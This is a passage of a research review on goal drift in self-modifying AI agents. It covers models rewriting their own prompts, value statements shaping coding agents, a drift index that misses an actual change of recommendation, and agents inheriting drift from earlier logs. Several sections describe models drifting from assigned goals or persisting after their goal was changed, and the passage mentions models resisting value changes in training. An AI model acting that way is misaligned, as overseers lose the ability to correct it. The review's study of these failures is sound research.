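They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, and that modifications affect the world only through the agent's behaviour. Their limits describe the worst case, and they don't claim a typical agent would do so badly. An agent that knew it was imperfect might be more reluctant to modify itself, but in this model the knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would make the same sort of errors when reasoning about its errors.

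The model also doesn't show whether the agent's values have changed. At each step the agent chooses a policy, and Tětek and colleagues measure misalignment by how much value that policy loses. If the losses are equal, a successor that has stopped caring about lives counts as just as misaligned as one that still cares but has forgotten how to place an order.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

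In most experiments on self-revision, a language model can change the text it reads but not its weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, test it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and then adopt or reject it. It could also declare itself finished at any time.

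In some runs, Stroganov gave the model no goal. In others, Stroganov told it to make itself happier, or to make a better version of itself and decide what "better" meant. Stroganov ran each model three times under each instruction, 54 runs in total, and normally allowed up to 20 versions of the prompt.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
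| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the model still didn't stop. Its prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run while the wording kept changing. In version 50, for example, the model mostly replaced labels and adjectives, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", and called the result a significant improvement.

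The instructions also affected how often models stopped. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs without an assigned goal, but in only 7 of the 18 runs that asked for a better version.

Stopping early is not in itself evidence that a model protects its goals. The Claude models usually explained that they stopped because they had tested the prompt and found nothing more to fix. A model could conclude that the prompt works well enough without caring whether its goals stay the same.

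The prompts give some evidence about values. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already in the first versions. No model wrote down a wish to deceive people or gain power. But the wording was less stable. Stroganov tracked four groups of words, about honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one group disappeared after appearing in an earlier version.

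In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness. The model might have removed it because it no longer cared about helping or because it would help without being told, and the deletion alone doesn't show which. Sonnet said that values produce the behaviour, so instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary.

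Training had given all the models something like values before they wrote anything. Stroganov asked five of them about their values without letting them edit anything, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more closely than any other model's. The stability of the prompts may therefore come largely from the weights, which nobody changed.

When told to improve, models mentioned the user in an average of 99% of their prompts. When told to become happier, they did so in 31%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the instruction may have changed only how salient users were. Testing whether users still mattered as much to the model would require giving the "happier" version a user with an urgent problem and seeing whether it helped. Stroganov analysed the text of the prompts, which can't settle this.

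### Whether the written values matter

Stroganov tested some of the edits to see whether they changed the models' answers. He took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated one answer to each with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each. He counted a preference only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

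None of GPT-4o's 20 comparisons produced a reliable preference, though they spanned almost all of the 101-version run. GPT-5.1's new prompts won 3 of 18 comparisons and lost 8. Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won 7 of 10, but most of those wins were against the empty prompt it had started with.

Each model was its own judge, so these results show which differences a model could detect, not which answers were better. Each model was run only three times per instruction. Stroganov discloses that he had writing help from Claude, the model family that did best.

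A model may rewrite its values a hundred times without noticeably changing its answers, but a short statement of values can also have a large effect. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions. In their main experiments, the agent could rewrite the program but not its own values, which the software restored before every session.

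They compared four sets of values, with ten runs for each set on each of six tasks. One control group had no values, and the other had a passage of irrelevant text. The "openness" values favoured bold changes, and the "conservation" values favoured proven methods. Averaged over the tasks, agents with the openness values scored higher than agents with no values, and agents with the conservation values scored lower.

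They also wrote different programs. One task was to write a program that draws a polygon under certain constraints. The final program still searched for a polygon column by column in every run with the conservation values, but used a more general kind of search in every run with the openness values.

These agents had the same task and scoring, so it isn't clear whether their values were fundamental. "Prefer bold changes" may have worked as advice on getting a high score, which would make the preference for boldness derived. Or the agent may have preferred boldness for its own sake. One could find out by proving to the agent that a cautious change would score higher and seeing which change it made.

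The wording of the values also mattered. When Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness values as strict rules, the average score on the polygon task fell from 571,927 to 559,659, though the new version was also longer, which may have contributed. On Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, the openness and conservation values led to almost the same score. So you can't rely on an agent's instructions to tell you what it values, even if the agent wrote them itself.

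### Agents that may edit their values

In a further experiment on the polygon task, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their values between sessions. These are three of the six groups:

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. On a preliminary reading, the value statements grew to several times their original length and became much more specific to the task.

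According to Omohundro's argument, the agent would have left the conservation values alone if they had been its fundamental goals. Its instructions to keep to proven methods gave it a second reason to do so. The simplest explanation for the rise in its score is that it treated the values as advice, found the advice bad and revised it. That would be a belief-driven change, which an agent trying to get a high score should welcome.

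This explanation fits the openness group less well. Learning what works should not have lowered that group's score, though the agents may have drawn the wrong lessons from their practice cases. Perhaps repeated editing weakened the original statement until the model returned to its usual behavior. That would move both groups towards the score of agents with no values, and both did move in that direction.

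Trying the revised statements on a different task would help decide between these explanations. Advice about polygons should make little difference to an agent learning to play a version of Tetris, another of the six tasks, whereas a new preference for bold or cautious changes should still affect what it does. Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a drift score counts

Developers who let a system revise itself repeatedly may want an automatic warning if its goals start to change. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a score called the Goal Drift Index. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, revise its answers to 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and factual accuracy. After each round, the system evaluated the answer and used the evaluation to write a prompt asking for a better one. The index compares the new answers with the original ones:

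GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term is a distance. "Meaning" compares numerical representations of what two answers are about, and "vocabulary" compares how often they use each word. "Structure" compares features such as length and number of lines. "Distribution" compares the recent answers as a group with the original ones.

Sahoo and colleagues used a small set of practice tasks to choose the index's weights, so that it matched human judgements of which answers had drifted. They set the alarm threshold at 0.44. The average index was below that in all three areas, between 0.32 and 0.36. Over the same rounds, the quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 for programming and from 0.678 to 0.704 for factual accuracy.

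Suppose the vaccine agent reorganises its long report recommending vaccine A into bullet points without changing the recommendation. If the distances are 0.1 for meaning, 0.7 for distribution, 0.9 for structure and 0.5 for vocabulary, the index is 0.49 and the alarm goes off. Now suppose the agent changes only the recommendation, to vaccine B. The distances might be 0.01, 0.02, 0 and 0.02, which give an index of about 0.01, far below the alarm threshold, although the agent is about to order a different vaccine.

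The index can't distinguish learning from a change of values either. A working program may look different from the broken one it replaced, so fixing an error can raise the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also miss a system that was misaligned to begin with, since the method measures only the distance from the starting point.

They also checked each answer against explicit rules, such as a ban on inventing facts, and counted 170 violations in the factual tasks and none in programming or mathematics. Designers who know what they want to preserve can learn more from this kind of check than from the index. The results warrant some caution because the paper gives the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

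Another way to measure drift is to look at what an agent does. In 2025, Arike and colleagues introduced a simulation in which a language model manages a portfolio of stocks. The system prompt gives it a goal, such as maximising profit, and it must choose between stocks that serve this goal and stocks that serve the opposite one, such as reducing emissions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use the simulation with this measure:

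Drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / total budget

S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, and M is the money in stocks that serve the other goal. If S is $70 and M is $30, the agent's drift is 0.3. The agent can't lower this figure by choosing its words carefully, but we can't tell from it why the money is in the wrong stocks.

### Drift from an inherited history

Arike and colleagues found that several models drifted from their goal over long simulations. According to Menon and colleagues, the results suggested that the main cause was pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever behaviour it finds in the text it is working from.

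Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. The system prompt gave the agent the goal of making a profit, while news reports and messages from stakeholders put pressure on it to take emissions into account. GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but the other models showed zero or near-zero drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then gave the other models the record of a 30-step simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had each continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done well on their own, drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

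Each model had the same weights and the same assigned goal in both experiments, so the inherited record must have made the difference. It could have done so by changing the model's beliefs. A model that sees 30 steps of past decisions in the record, with no sign that anybody objected, might conclude that its employers don't mind them.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether the models had misunderstood the task. They compared two system prompts, only one of which stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini often strayed from the goal with the vaguer prompt but followed it consistently with the explicit one, so its apparent drift came at least partly from misunderstanding the task. For most of the other models, the clearer prompt made little difference.

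Some models stated the correct goal but didn't fully pursue it. In one version of the experiment, the system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions for the first 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first 42 steps before another model took over. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited. They seem to have known their goal, and their new investments served it, so poor planning explains the failure better than a change of values does.

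In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Menon and colleagues allow that the models may not have noticed the edit, in which case their investments would look the same as if they were protecting their goal from modification. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts was much better at switching, which fits this explanation, since a model that rereads its instructions is more likely to notice a change in them. Asking the models to state their goal before each trade would have tested this more directly.

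An inherited record could also cause something like a standpoint change if the model treats another agent's decisions as its own. The researchers suspected that models might be more easily led astray by their own past messages. A proper test would have to give a model the same history twice, changing only its supposed author.

Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room, in which the agent had to put insured patients first while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Their results there suggest that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

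Self-revising systems often leave records for their successors. In Stroganov's experiment, each version of a model wrote a message to the next, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment, the agents read a log of earlier sessions. A successor could therefore pick up its predecessor's mistakes from these records, even if it is more capable.

### Changes to text and changes to weights

None of these experiments changed a model's weights. If an edited prompt or an inherited record has altered a model's behaviour, an experimenter can remove that text and run the model again. If the old behaviour returns, the text caused the change. The altered behaviour may still do harm in the meantime, because an agent acts on its prompt and notes as well as its weights.

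Changes to code are harder to undo in this way. After 15 sessions, someone could delete the conservation values from an agent's instructions, but the agent would still have the program it wrote because of those values. Liang and colleagues observe that later sessions inherit such choices.

Changes to weights are even harder to undo. Restoring a saved copy of the old weights reverses any change in the model's values, but it also erases everything the model has learned since. The mathematics scores that Fan and colleagues reported don't measure whether a model that edits its own weights also changes its preferences. Researchers have observed models resisting changes to their values during training.

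A more informative experiment would let a model edit its weights many times and save every version. The experimenters could then show the original model the evidence the later versions had seen and ask it to judge their decisions. If it still disagreed with those decisions, learning alone would probably not explain the change.

Such an experiment might have to run for a long time. Stroganov normally stopped after 20 versions, and Sahoo and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds. In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues describe, the vaccine agent's first 44 versions would pass every test of how well they ordered vaccines.
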